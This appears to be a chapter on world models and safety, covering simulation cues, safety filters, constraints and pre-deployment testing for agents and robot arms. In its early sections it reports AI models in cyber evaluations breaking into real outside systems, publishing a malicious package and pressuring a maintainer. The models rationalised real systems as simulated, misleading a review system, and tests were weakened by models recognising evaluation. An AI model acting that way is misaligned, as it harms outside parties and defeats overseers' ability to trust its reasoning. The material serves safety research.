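Learned simulators can leave several kinds of cue that a world is simulated. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) notes that a predicted video can look perfect but be physically impossible, and that a model that scores well on recordings can drift badly once an agent acts in it. A simulator can also omit the consequences of an action, so that a deleted file still opens. When language models play the people in a test, the way they converse can show that they are simulated. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a comparison in which simulated customers asked more questions, were more polite and took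 turns less naturally than real people in four countries.

Most experiments on how agents respond to such cues use language models. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six of them tasks with a hidden hazard, such as clearing a knife off a cutting board when the only free surface is a child's toy box. The models chose the hazardous action in 14% of episodes when asked in a chat what a robot should do, and carried it out in 47% when they controlled a simulated robot arm. The whole increase came from the three models with downloadable weights, one of which went from 2% to 80%. Safe answers in the chat were therefore poor evidence that a model would act safely when controlling the arm.

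The models rarely remarked that the arm's camera pictures weren't photorealistic, but they were more suspicious of the situation itself. Early versions of the test presented the hazard at once, and the models often suspected they were being tested, so Alt put one or two harmless tasks first. The models with downloadable weights acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test, so a simulated test may understate the danger in real use. However, this simulator was conventional, not a learned world model.

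In a UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave eight models security tasks in which a language model wrote everything the computer returned, much as a text world model does. In 89% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and the other models in under 10%.

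Real systems can produce the same cues that agents associate with simulations. In one of the Claude incidents, a model counted a reply that arrived in 0.155 seconds as a sign of simulation because it judged this too fast for a genuine connection. Mythos 5 treated the year 2026 on the system clock as proof that its environment was staged. Both models were on the real internet, and the date was correct.

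### The four incidents

Each incident began as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner, Irregular, had left a connection open. The prompts set no limits on where the models could look. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its public products. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

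Mythos 5 found instructions for employees of a fictional company to install a software package that didn't exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. To get the email address it needed to register, it looked for a phone number and for cryptocurrency to pay for the number, before finding a free email provider. Early on, it noted that uploading to the real registry would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but it then convinced itself that the registry was simulated. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

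An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the test environment automatically shut that machine down. The model ran many checks on whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It then attacked machines at neighbouring addresses, which it believed were other contestants' targets, and broke into one. When it recognized the name of a real company, it declared the system out of scope and stopped.

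Claude Opus 4.7 instead made a mistake about permission. It recognized that it had reached a real company's website but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because the company's name nearly matched the fictional target's and the exercise network could reach the site. The model downloaded user records and deleted an account.

Anthropic has studied the fourth incident in less depth. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software blocked the command. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into an outside machine that it assumed was part of the exercise.

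### Biased reasoning and recklessness

Anthropic concluded that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, which it calls biased reasoning. To test for this, its researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly described a result as real in only 1% of its steps. For the internal research model, the figures were 66% and 31% while it was checking whether the internet was real.

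Mythos 5 also changed its answers as the run went on. The researchers stopped at many points in the record and asked it whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged that they might in nearly 90% of answers soon after it committed to uploading the package, but almost never did by the time it published the package. At one point it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1–2% and carried on. Under the rule above, cutting that chance from 5% to 1% lets an agent accept five times as much harm for the same benefit.

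The researchers then returned to saved points in the record, changed what the model saw, and let it continue.

| Model | Change | What the model then did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | Mentioned this possibility in 88% of cases instead of 11%, but still acted outside its test environment in about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A line identifying the host as live on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by its original route, though 22% of runs looked for a simulated way to do it |
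| Internal research model | An inserted thought that the environment was real | Stopped every time, compared with 5.5% without the change |
| Internal research model | Permission to abandon a broken task | Gave up every time within four turns of finding its target dead |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | Acted against the company about as often as before (67%, compared with 69%) |
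| Opus 4.7 | A banner prohibiting access | Acted against the company in 23% of cases, mostly just reading data |

Mythos 5's results are the strongest evidence of recklessness, which Anthropic defines as a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. When the model was given more evidence that the internet was real, its writing changed but its actions stayed the same. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before the next action, but only 40% when given three turns earlier. Opus 4.7 responded to clues about permission but not to clues about reality, which is consistent with it having made a different mistake.

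One weakness of these experiments is that the researchers restarted the models partway through runs that had already gone wrong. A model may continue a harmful course partly because the record shows it is already under way. Anthropic also looked for signs that Mythos 5's internal activity represented the internet as real while the model wrote that it was simulated. It found some, but the tools that translate this activity into words can invent explanations, and Anthropic considers the evidence weak.

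The false reasoning also misled the system Anthropic uses to review records after a run. In a test, the system flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, commands and results, it flagged about 50%. A reviewer may therefore catch some failures more reliably without reading the agent's explanation.

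### Why Anthropic revised its July account

Anthropic first disclosed three of the incidents on July 30, keeping its analysis short so that it could disclose them quickly. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It placed the main fault in the test set-up and said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they met were simulated. By August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed the models' reasoning and their willingness to cause harm for a narrow goal. The September assessment added that Anthropic should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

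The July account had also described it as somewhat reassuring that the internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped by itself. But in the later experiments, when the researchers restarted that model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts, so the original decision may have been luck.

A separate incident makes it harder to blame the test set-up alone. In July, UK AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for its own capture-the-flag tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in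 AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi and colleagues reran this attack in a simulation and edited the summary the model used as its memory of earlier work. They added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. With about four of these statements, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs. The model evidently had the information it needed but often didn't act on it.

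The model's arguments for treating the maintainer as fake were poor. In 90% of its answers, it cited as evidence a project file with instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers counted 15 types of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They suspect that training rewarded reasoning that helped to finish tasks, whether or not it was true, but they had no access to the training data.

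Most of this analysis comes from the developer of the models and from an institute whose own test went wrong. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, to investigate the four incidents with wide access to records and staff. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings. Its October report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is separate from that investigation and relies only on Anthropic's August risk report.

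### Replications and their limits

To compare more models, Anthropic built simulated capture-the-flag tasks that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. It counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious software, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did at least one of these in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1.

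UK AISI ran 100 scenarios of its own and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. The two tests count different actions, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but Mythos 5 did worst in both.

In every severely harmful run of Anthropic's test, the model had stated that at least part of its situation was fake. The model was right, because the test was a simulation. An automated auditor was also trying to draw out bad behaviour. The rates therefore don't measure how often these models would harm anyone in real work. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

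Unlike these agents, a robot planning with V-JEPA 2 never has to work out which movements are real, because the program sends candidate movements to the predictor and only the chosen one to the motors. A language-model agent could mistake predicted results for real ones, or real for predicted, if it keeps both in the same written history. The Claude incidents didn't involve this arrangement, so they don't show how often that would happen.

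Training may explain part of the difference between the Claude models. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, and one of them practised on impossible tasks where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version, partly because employees found it more usable, and now considers it a mistake to have left out this practice. In a later experiment, more training of this kind lowered the average score for biased reasoning from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a ten-point scale, while the released version scored about 4.1. Anthropic also advises testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if the environment differs from what the testers expected.

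### How awareness of tests weakens them

The newer models may also have done better because they recognized the test. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of awareness that can distort results. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may behave worse than it would in reality, so the test overstates the danger. The test can also understate the danger, because a model may behave better than usual if it thinks somebody is checking its behaviour.

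A simple case shows how much this second effect can hide. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognizes a safety test, which happens in a share *w* of runs, and otherwise misbehaves at a rate *m*. The test then measures

*(1 − w) × m*

A 1% misbehavior rate in testing could come from a model that never recognizes the test and misbehaves 1% of the time, or from one that recognizes 90% of tests, behaves well in those, and misbehaves in 10% of ordinary situations. Repeating the same test can't show which kind of model it is.

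In only 2% of runs of UK AISI's scenarios did Mythos 5 consider that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). The newer Anthropic models attacked far less often but raised this possibility much more often, so the institute can't say whether they are better behaved or better at spotting tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model too often mentioned that it was being tested.

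Developers now track this awareness in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview, an earlier model, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of records from the main behavioural tests. OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6.1 Sol, which Järviniemi and colleagues cite, reports that in 0.76% of OpenAI's internal traffic, the model's reasoning showed signs that it mistook real work for a simulation. A model's statement that it is in a simulation is therefore weak evidence that it is.

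Developers can make tests harder to recognize. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) measured signs of test awareness in GPT-5.2 and found them roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional alignment tests as in ordinary use. In tests that imitated ordinary use, the rate was much closer to that of ordinary use itself. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), the simulator drafts several possible next steps, a copy of the tested model suggests how to make them more realistic, and the test continues with the most convincing one. This worked best when the researchers also ran the model inside software like that of a real coding agent.

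Even with more realistic tests, evaluators must decide how to treat a model that misbehaves and correctly states that nothing was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend still treating the behaviour as important evidence of a fault, because the same model may say the same thing when the situation is real. By that standard, a robot arm that hits a simulated hand fails the test, even if it correctly recognized that the hand was simulated.

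## Which constraints can stop a wrong prediction from becoming a harmful action?

A limit that works without the world model, such as a cap on how hard a robot arm can push, should give the most dependable protection, because a wrong prediction can't disable it. But such limits cover only a few kinds of harm. To prevent others, such as spills, developers use constraints that rely on the world model's predictions. These have reduced failures in tests, but they can fail when the predictions are wrong. Some change what the agent learns during training, while others change or block its actions as it works.

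### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

An agent that trains in imagination can learn to avoid actions whose results the world model can't predict well. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, lower the reward for such actions:

*penalized reward = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)*

Here *r* is the predicted reward, *u* is the model's estimated error for that action, and λ sets the penalty's strength. In the cup-lifting example, the faulty world model scored both the straight route and the longer one at 0.89. If its recordings contain few movements along the straight route, *u* might add up to 0.3 for that route and 0.05 for the longer one. With λ = 1, the scores become 0.59 and 0.84. The arm takes the longer route, although the model is still wrong about the hand.

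Yu and colleagues prove that the penalty makes predicted scores cautious, provided that *u* never underestimates the model's error. If λ is γ*R*max/(1 − γ), the penalty at each step covers the largest change in score that an error there can cause, which is the same worst case as in the simulation lemma. The penalized score therefore can't exceed the real one. The learned policy's real score is also at least

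*(real score of any other policy) − 2λ × (total uncertainty which that policy meets)*

The agent therefore loses little if some good policy stays close to the data, but it may lose a lot if the best behaviour lies far from it.

This guarantee is hard to use. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, λ would have to be 99, so an error of 0.01 would cancel almost all the reward for a step. In practice, developers choose λ by hand. Nobody knows the model's true error, so Yu and colleagues train several networks and use the largest standard deviation that any of them predicts. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee.

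The penalty still worked well in simulation. On 11 of 12 sets of recordings, it raised the average score compared with the same kind of agent without it. In another test, the recordings showed a four-legged robot running straight ahead, and the agent had to learn to run at an angle of 30 degrees. It scored 2,531 with the penalty and 14 without. The exception among the 12 sets was a one-legged robot whose recordings came partly from an expert. Caution about unfamiliar actions evidently did more harm than good there, since the agent scored 24 with the penalty and 56 without, while a policy that simply imitated the recordings scored 112.

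The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still lists such penalties among the usual methods for learning from fixed recordings. It also describes MOReL, a stricter version that discourages the agent from leaving familiar situations at all. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts Yu and colleagues' penalty for real robots. These methods protect only the agent's reward, so they don't address harms that the reward leaves out.

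### Keeping predicted harm within a budget

A large enough reward can outweigh a fixed penalty, including a penalty for harm. Many developers therefore have the world model predict harm separately, as a cost, and look for the policy that earns the most reward while its average cost stays within a budget *d*. Training multiplies the cost by a weight η and keeps adjusting that weight, which can't fall below zero:

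*new η = η + step size × (average predicted cost − d)*

Suppose the budget allows the arm to touch the hand in 1% of lifts, but its policy does so in 5% of rollouts. The weight on contact then rises until slower or longer movements score better than fast, direct ones. Once contacts fall below 1%, the weight falls and the arm can move a little faster.

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) added a limit on safety violations to the Dreamer method and to decision-time planning. Its planner predicts the reward and safety violations of many candidate plans. If enough plans meet the limit, it keeps refining the ones with the highest reward. If too few do, it refines the ones with the fewest predicted violations, so the agent still acts when no plan it has found meets the limit. On five simulated navigation tasks with camera images, the version that trained a policy in imagination earned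 about as much reward as an earlier method, LAMBDA, and reduced safety violations by 94% compared with it. The improvement depended heavily on design choices that affect how well the model represents the scene, such as the size of its internal state.

*SafeDojo* limits the predicted collision risk of vision-language-action models. A small network estimates the probability of contact at each step of a rollout, and the average over the 16 riskiest steps must stay below 0.2. The network learned from 1,500 simulated attempts, half of which included collisions. On simulated tasks with obstacles near the target, *SafeDojo* completed 53% of attempts without a collision, compared with 45% for the best competing method. When the obstacles were elsewhere along the robot's path, the two methods had nearly the same rate. In five tasks on real robots, *SafeDojo* completed 70% of attempts without a collision.

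The policy easily met its budget in the world model, with a predicted cost of 0.10, but in about 11% of the simulated attempts with nearby obstacles, it completed the task and hit something on the way. The paper acknowledges that meeting the predicted budget doesn't establish that the robot will meet a real one. The cost also depends only on whether contact occurred, not on how severe it was, so brushing a sleeve counts the same as crushing a finger.

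Performance can depend heavily on the initial weight. In one SafeDojo task, raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 increased collision-free success from 38% to 58%, but at 0.6 success fell to 26%. Too much weight on avoiding harm can make a policy worse at the task without making it any more likely to complete the task safely.

### Replanning and falling back on a safe policy

An agent can limit the effect of a wrong prediction by replanning after every action, as V-JEPA 2 does. This helps most when the surroundings change. In a simulated task with moving obstacles, SafeDreamer earned more reward when it planned before each action than when it used a policy trained in imagination. However, replanning corrects only errors that the agent's sensors detect in time, and it requires computation at every step.

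An agent can also keep a cautious policy in reserve for when its plans are unreliable. SPOWL, a method from Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, does this in four steps:

1. The agent predicts what its safe policy would do over the next three steps, and averages the reward and cost of several such rollouts.
2. It searches for plans with at least that much reward and no more than that cost.
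3. It compares the best plan's first action with the safe policy's action, using learned estimates of long-term reward and cost.
4. It performs the planned action only if that action is at least as good on both measures. Otherwise it follows the safe policy.

The planner supplied more than 60% of the actions. The table shows average reward and cost per episode on four simulated tasks. TD-MPC2 is a planning method that ignores safety.

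| Task | TD-MPC2: reward, cost | SafeDreamer: reward, cost | SPOWL: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot reaches a goal | 27.5, 52.3 | 12.0, 10.3 | 26.9, 1.5 |
| The same with more obstacles | 27.4, 179.0 | 5.2, 0 | 13.7, 4.8 |
| Simple robot presses buttons | 33.4, 103.3 | 0.1, 0.3 | 10.0, 5.4 |
| Car reaches a goal | 34.8, 51.2 | 6.6, 0 | 31.3, 1.0 |

SPOWL lost little reward on the easier tasks but half or more on the others. SafeDreamer often committed no safety violations because it achieved very little. Huang and colleagues report much better results for SafeDreamer in their tests, most of which used camera images instead of the position and distance readings used here, so the loss of reward depends partly on the set-up.

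The switch compares two estimates from the same learned networks, so it isn't an independent check. If the networks underestimate the cost of the planned action, the agent will perform it. When Latyshev and colleagues trained their cost estimates on the lowest value from a group of networks instead of the average, the agent committed dangerous violations. SPOWL can also violate limits early in training, before its safe policy has become safe.

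### How a safety filter decides when to intervene

A safety filter checks each action that a planner, a policy or a person proposes, and replaces those it predicts to be unsafe. On a robot arm, for example, the filter must intervene before the gripper touches a person's hand, but stopping every approach would make the arm useless.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis solves this by working backwards from failure. Engineers first define a margin ℓ(*s*), which is positive in acceptable states and negative in failed ones. For the arm, it could be the distance between the gripper and the hand. The analysis then calculates a value for every state:

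*V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max*ₐ *V(next state after a) }*

*V* is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it does its best from now on. Suppose the gripper is moving towards the hand at half a metre per second and needs about 6 centimetres to brake. At a distance of 10 centimetres, *V* is about 4 centimetres, and the arm can still avoid contact. At 5 centimetres, *V* is about −1 centimetre, and no action can prevent contact. All the states with a negative *V* make up the unsafe set.

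Because *V* records the worst moment rather than a total, later success can't make up for a collision. The calculation also produces a safety policy, which always takes the action with the highest *V*. The filter lets the proposed action through if *V* stays above a small threshold, and otherwise switches to the safety policy.

A safety filter can keep a robot out of the unsafe set indefinitely if the robot starts outside it and the filter knows the exact state, the exact effect of every action and the correct definition of failure. *When World Models Lie* notes that formal guarantees for classical filters rest on assumptions like these. These assumptions are reasonable for a vehicle with a few measured variables, but not for a robot handling a soft bag of candy.

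### Safety filters inside a world model

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter for exactly that bag. It runs the analysis on the internal state of a learned world model:

1. The team recorded a robot arm handling an open bag of Skittles: 1,000 runs of random movements, 150 careful lifts and 150 lifts that spilled candy. These recordings trained the world model.
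2. People labelled the images that showed spilled candy. A classifier learned to recognize a spill from the model's internal state, and its output became the margin ℓ.
3. A learning algorithm estimated *V* and trained the safety policy on rollouts in the world model. An exact calculation is impossible when the internal state contains hundreds of numbers or more.
4. At work, the filter uses the world model to predict the result of each proposed action one step ahead, 15 times a second, and checks the *V* of that predicted state.

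The researchers first tested the method on a simulated vehicle for which they could calculate the right answer. The safety policy avoided an obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting points where a perfect controller could have done so. A version given the vehicle's true position avoided it from 246. They then had a simulated arm lift a block from between two others. With the filter, a neighbouring block fell in 20% of runs instead of 36%, and the success rate rose from 64% to 80%. Halfway through one run, when the blocks had only begun to tip, the filter predicted that they would fall.

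For the real robot, the team trained a careless policy by teaching it to lift sealed bags from the wrong end. It spilled candy from open bags in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single piece. A careful policy lost only one piece in its 15 runs whether or not the filter was on, so the filter didn't interfere with it. The samples are small, but they show a learned filter preventing a kind of harm that engineers couldn't easily describe in equations.

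The filter worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but not with bags of classic or peanut M&M's, which are stiffer and hold candy of a different weight. With the classic M&M's, the safety policy took over before the spill but couldn't prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the model recognized the bag but wrongly predicted how it would move. They say the practical version of their method has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the estimate of *V* can all be wrong.

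Their filter also needs retraining whenever someone adds a new constraint. *AnySafe* (2025) avoids this by training the filter on many possible constraints, so a user can specify a new one with an image while the robot is working.

Filters based on explicit geometry can offer stronger guarantees, but they need accurate shapes and carefully calibrated cameras. They can also make the robot complete fewer tasks. In SafeDojo's tests with nearby obstacles, one such filter, AEGIS, reduced the share of tasks completed from 52% to 32%. Collisions became rarer among the completed tasks, but the share of tasks completed without a collision still fell from 39% to 28.5%.

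### Filters that account for uncertainty

A learned filter can be most confident where its world model is least reliable. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a small car that never entered a certain dangerous area. When the model had to predict what would happen if the car drove into that area, its rollout showed the car teleporting to a safe place. A filter that relies on this rollout would let the car drive in.

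Their method, UNISafe, treats high uncertainty as another kind of failure. As in Wendl and colleagues' race-car method, the uncertainty *u* is the disagreement among several networks. The new margin is the smaller of the old margin and a multiple of (ε − *u*), where ε is the highest uncertainty the filter accepts. The reachability analysis therefore steers the robot away from states that would lead to known failures or to unpredictable states.

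The team tested this on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The table shows the results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Failed | Succeeded safely | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |
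| UNISafe with a measure that doesn't separate out chance | 18% | 54% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate, but it replaced more than a third of the actions. The version in the last row also avoided situations that are naturally variable, and it left over a quarter of the tasks unfinished, which shows why the kind of uncertainty a filter measures matters. UNISafe also prevented more collapses than the older filter when a real robot arm played Jenga.

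UNISafe sets its threshold, ε, with a statistical method, conformal prediction. It measures uncertainty on recordings kept out of training, then chooses ε so that a given share of them, say 95%, count as familiar. This guarantees that false alarms will be rare on new data of the same kind, but not that the filter will detect unfamiliar situations. Seo and colleagues don't claim a guarantee for the system as a whole. On the simulated car, raising ε by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states that the filter recognized from 95% to 43%.

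*When World Models Lie* describes a filter that adjusts how strict it is during use. It compares each predicted internal state with the one computed from the next observation. When recent errors are larger, the filter covers a wider range of possible states, and it scores an action by the worst *V* in that range. This can help when a robot picks up an unfamiliar bag and the predictions are already wrong during the first movements, but not when the first detectable error occurs at the same time as the harm.

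### A blind spot that the planner and the filter share

Suppose the arm blocks the camera's view and the world model loses track of the person's hand, as in the earlier account of a collision. The gripper is 10 centimetres from the hand and moving towards it at half a metre per second. The planner predicts an empty counter, so it proposes to continue for another tenth of a second. That would reduce *V* from 4 centimetres to −1 and make contact unavoidable.

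The filter starts from the same internal state, in which the nearest object is the shelf, 40 centimetres away. It therefore calculates a *V* of about 34 and approves the movement. Taking uncertainty into account doesn't help, because the recordings contain thousands of movements over an empty counter and the networks all make the same prediction. Comparing predictions with observations doesn't help either, because the hand is still out of the camera's view and the prediction appears correct.

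*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) states that a filter can distinguish two situations only if its encoder, the network that turns images into an internal state, represents them differently. If a counter with a hand on it and a counter without one have the same internal state, the filter must either allow the movement in both cases or block it in both. The paper compares adding a safety classifier to a finished world model, including safety labels in the model's own training, and training a separate encoder on safety labels alone. A separate encoder might keep information about a hand that the planner's encoder discards. But if both use the same blocked camera, neither can recover what the image doesn't show.

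The filter can even make such a situation more dangerous if people trust its approval and stop watching. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "predictive safety illusion", in which a confident but wrong forecast makes an unsafe action look certified as safe.

### Limits that don't depend on the world model

Now suppose that a laser scanner beside the counter covers the space under the arm. It has its own processor and a direct connection to the brakes, and it stops the arm when anything resembling a hand comes within 20 centimetres of the gripper. If the arm reacts within a tenth of a second, it stops about 9 centimetres short of the hand, even though the planner and the filter still predict an empty counter.

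A force limit can reduce the harm if the scanner also misses the hand. The controller described earlier pushes with 10 newtons for every centimetre between the arm and its target, so the force reaches 50 newtons when the target is 5 centimetres beyond the hand. A wrist sensor set to 10 newtons triggers when the target is 1 centimetre beyond the hand. If the arm takes a hundredth of a second to respond, the target moves another half centimetre and the force peaks at 15 newtons before the arm backs away. This calculation leaves out the arm's momentum, so it doesn't cover the first impact. A speed limit would reduce the energy of that impact.

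*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, recommends keeping protection against excessive force and collisions independent of the model that performs the task, with no direct way for that model to override it. Mechanical features such as lighter arms, rounded surfaces, or clutches that slip under load can help without any software. The argument for these limits comes from engineering principles, and the survey doesn't report an experiment that measured how many injuries they prevent when a world model is wrong.

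These limits provide narrow guarantees that are easy to check. A force limit keeps the pushing force low if the sensor works, the response is fast enough, and contact happens where the sensor can measure it. Two sensors may fail together if they share a power supply, a clock or a calibration error. The limits also make the arm work more slowly, and it may stop whenever it misidentifies a cup as a hand.

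Stopping isn't always safe either. A balancing robot may fall over if its motors stop, and an arm that freezes while holding a hot drink over someone's lap leaves that person at risk of a burn. The survey therefore recommends planning a suitable response for each task, such as backing away slowly or putting the load down. Force limits also don't prevent candy from spilling out of a bag, so filters based on world models remain useful.

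Software agents can have similar limits. If an agent runs without administrator rights, the operating system will stop it from deleting system programs, no matter what its world model predicts a clean-up command will do. The agent could still delete any file it has permission to change.

### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes replacing separate safeguards with a proof that covers the whole system. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof can also guarantee a limit on the probability of harm, such as less than a one-in-a-million chance of harmful contact per lift.

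The paper argues that AI systems may soon be at least as critical to safety as the infrastructure that already has to meet strict standards. Above some level of risk or capability, it therefore argues, developers should have to show that their systems are safe. Under this rule, having no known accidents would not be enough to justify using the robot arm. The paper also argues that safety guarantees could be feasible and that systems with them could remain competitive.

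The proof covers only the model of the kitchen, so if the model leaves out a person's hand, even a flawless proof can certify a movement that injures them. The specification can be incomplete too. A rule against touching people doesn't rule out spilling coffee on them, and nobody knows how to write down every effect that people would consider harmful. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* makes the related point that formal guarantees hold only under their stated assumptions, and that verified components may not form a safe system if their assumptions conflict.

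One reply is that the world model can allow for every place the hand might be, instead of predicting where it is. Suppose it assumes only that a hand moves at no more than 2 metres per second. An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second needs 0.35 seconds to react and stop. In that time the hand could travel 70 centimetres and the arm 11, so proving that the arm always stops before contact would require keeping them 81 centimetres apart. A slower arm stops sooner, so at 0.1 metres per second the required distance falls to about 31 centimetres. The guarantee is now much more believable, but an arm that must keep this distance can hardly work at the same counter as a person.

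This trade-off is less severe where people wrote the rules of the environment. A verifier could use an operating system's permission rules to prove that a program can't change files outside its own folder, assuming the operating system and hardware work correctly. The physical robots described here are much further from such a proof. Nakamura and colleagues offer no formal assurance for their filter, and the statistical guarantee in UNISafe covers only how often the filter mistakes familiar situations for unfamiliar ones. To certify the cup-lifting arm, developers would also have to prove a limit on how wrong its world model can be about a hand its camera can't see.

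## What should be tested before such an agent is deployed?

Developers should test whether the world model predicts dangers correctly, whether the planner uses those predictions to choose safe plans, whether the complete machine acts safely, and whether it stays safe through months of use and updates. Simulated tests are good for comparing policies and finding weaknesses, but showing that a serious harm is rare takes far more real-world experience than any robot study has yet collected.

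### Four levels of evidence

The safety survey by Wang and colleagues sorts evidence into four levels and warns that success at one doesn't establish success at the next. Applied to the cup-lifting arm, they look like this:

| Level | What to measure | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | How often the model keeps track of a hand the camera can't see, and how fast its errors grow over a rollout | Whether the remaining errors change the arm's choices |
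| Planning | How often the plan the model ranks first is really safe | Whether the arm carries out the plan accurately and in time |
| Behaviour | Contacts, near misses, the smallest distance to the hand, and recoveries | Whether the results hold in other kitchens and over longer use |
| Sustained operation | Time to detect a fault, number of interventions, and new failures after updates | Hazards that haven't occurred yet |

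*WorldArena 2.0* shows that a model can predict better than a rival and still lead to worse robot performance. By one measure of image similarity, a model called Genie Envisioner predicted touch-sensor readings better than another, Vidar (0.456 against 0.278). Yet the robot never inserted an HDMI plug with Genie Envisioner, and succeeded 70% of the time with Vidar. In *RoboWM-Bench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) converted predicted videos into robot movements and ran them in a physics simulator. Movements derived from realistic videos often failed, especially in long tasks and with soft objects such as towels.

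A planner can rank its candidate actions perfectly and still cause harm if none of them is safe. A robot that behaves well in the laboratory can become dangerous when a camera slips, a joint wears out or an update changes the model. There is least evidence about sustained operation. According to the survey, most studies test a single detector, safety switch or release, not a series of updates.

In behavioural tests, an ordinary success rate can hide harm. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore recommends a safe-success rate, the share of all trials in which the robot completes the task without an unacceptable violation. Suppose the arm attempts 100 lifts and shelves the cup in 90, but hits the hand in 6 of those 90. In the other 10, it stops safely 8 times and hits the hand twice. The ordinary success rate is 90% and the safe-success rate is 84%. The test report should also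 list all eight contacts by severity, because neither rate reflects how serious they were.

### Errors that change which plan looks safe

To test for decision-critical errors, the ones that change which plans look safe, developers need a trusted reference to compare the world model with. Let *G* be the list of safety judgements that follow from a model, given a fixed situation and a fixed set of plans. Wang and colleagues define

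*decision-critical error = 1 if G(reference) ≠ G(world model), otherwise 0*

In the following invented example, the arm may use any route with less than a 2% chance of touching the hand.

| Route | Reference risk | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 10% | 30% | 1.5% |
| Up and over | 1% | 0.2% | 1% |
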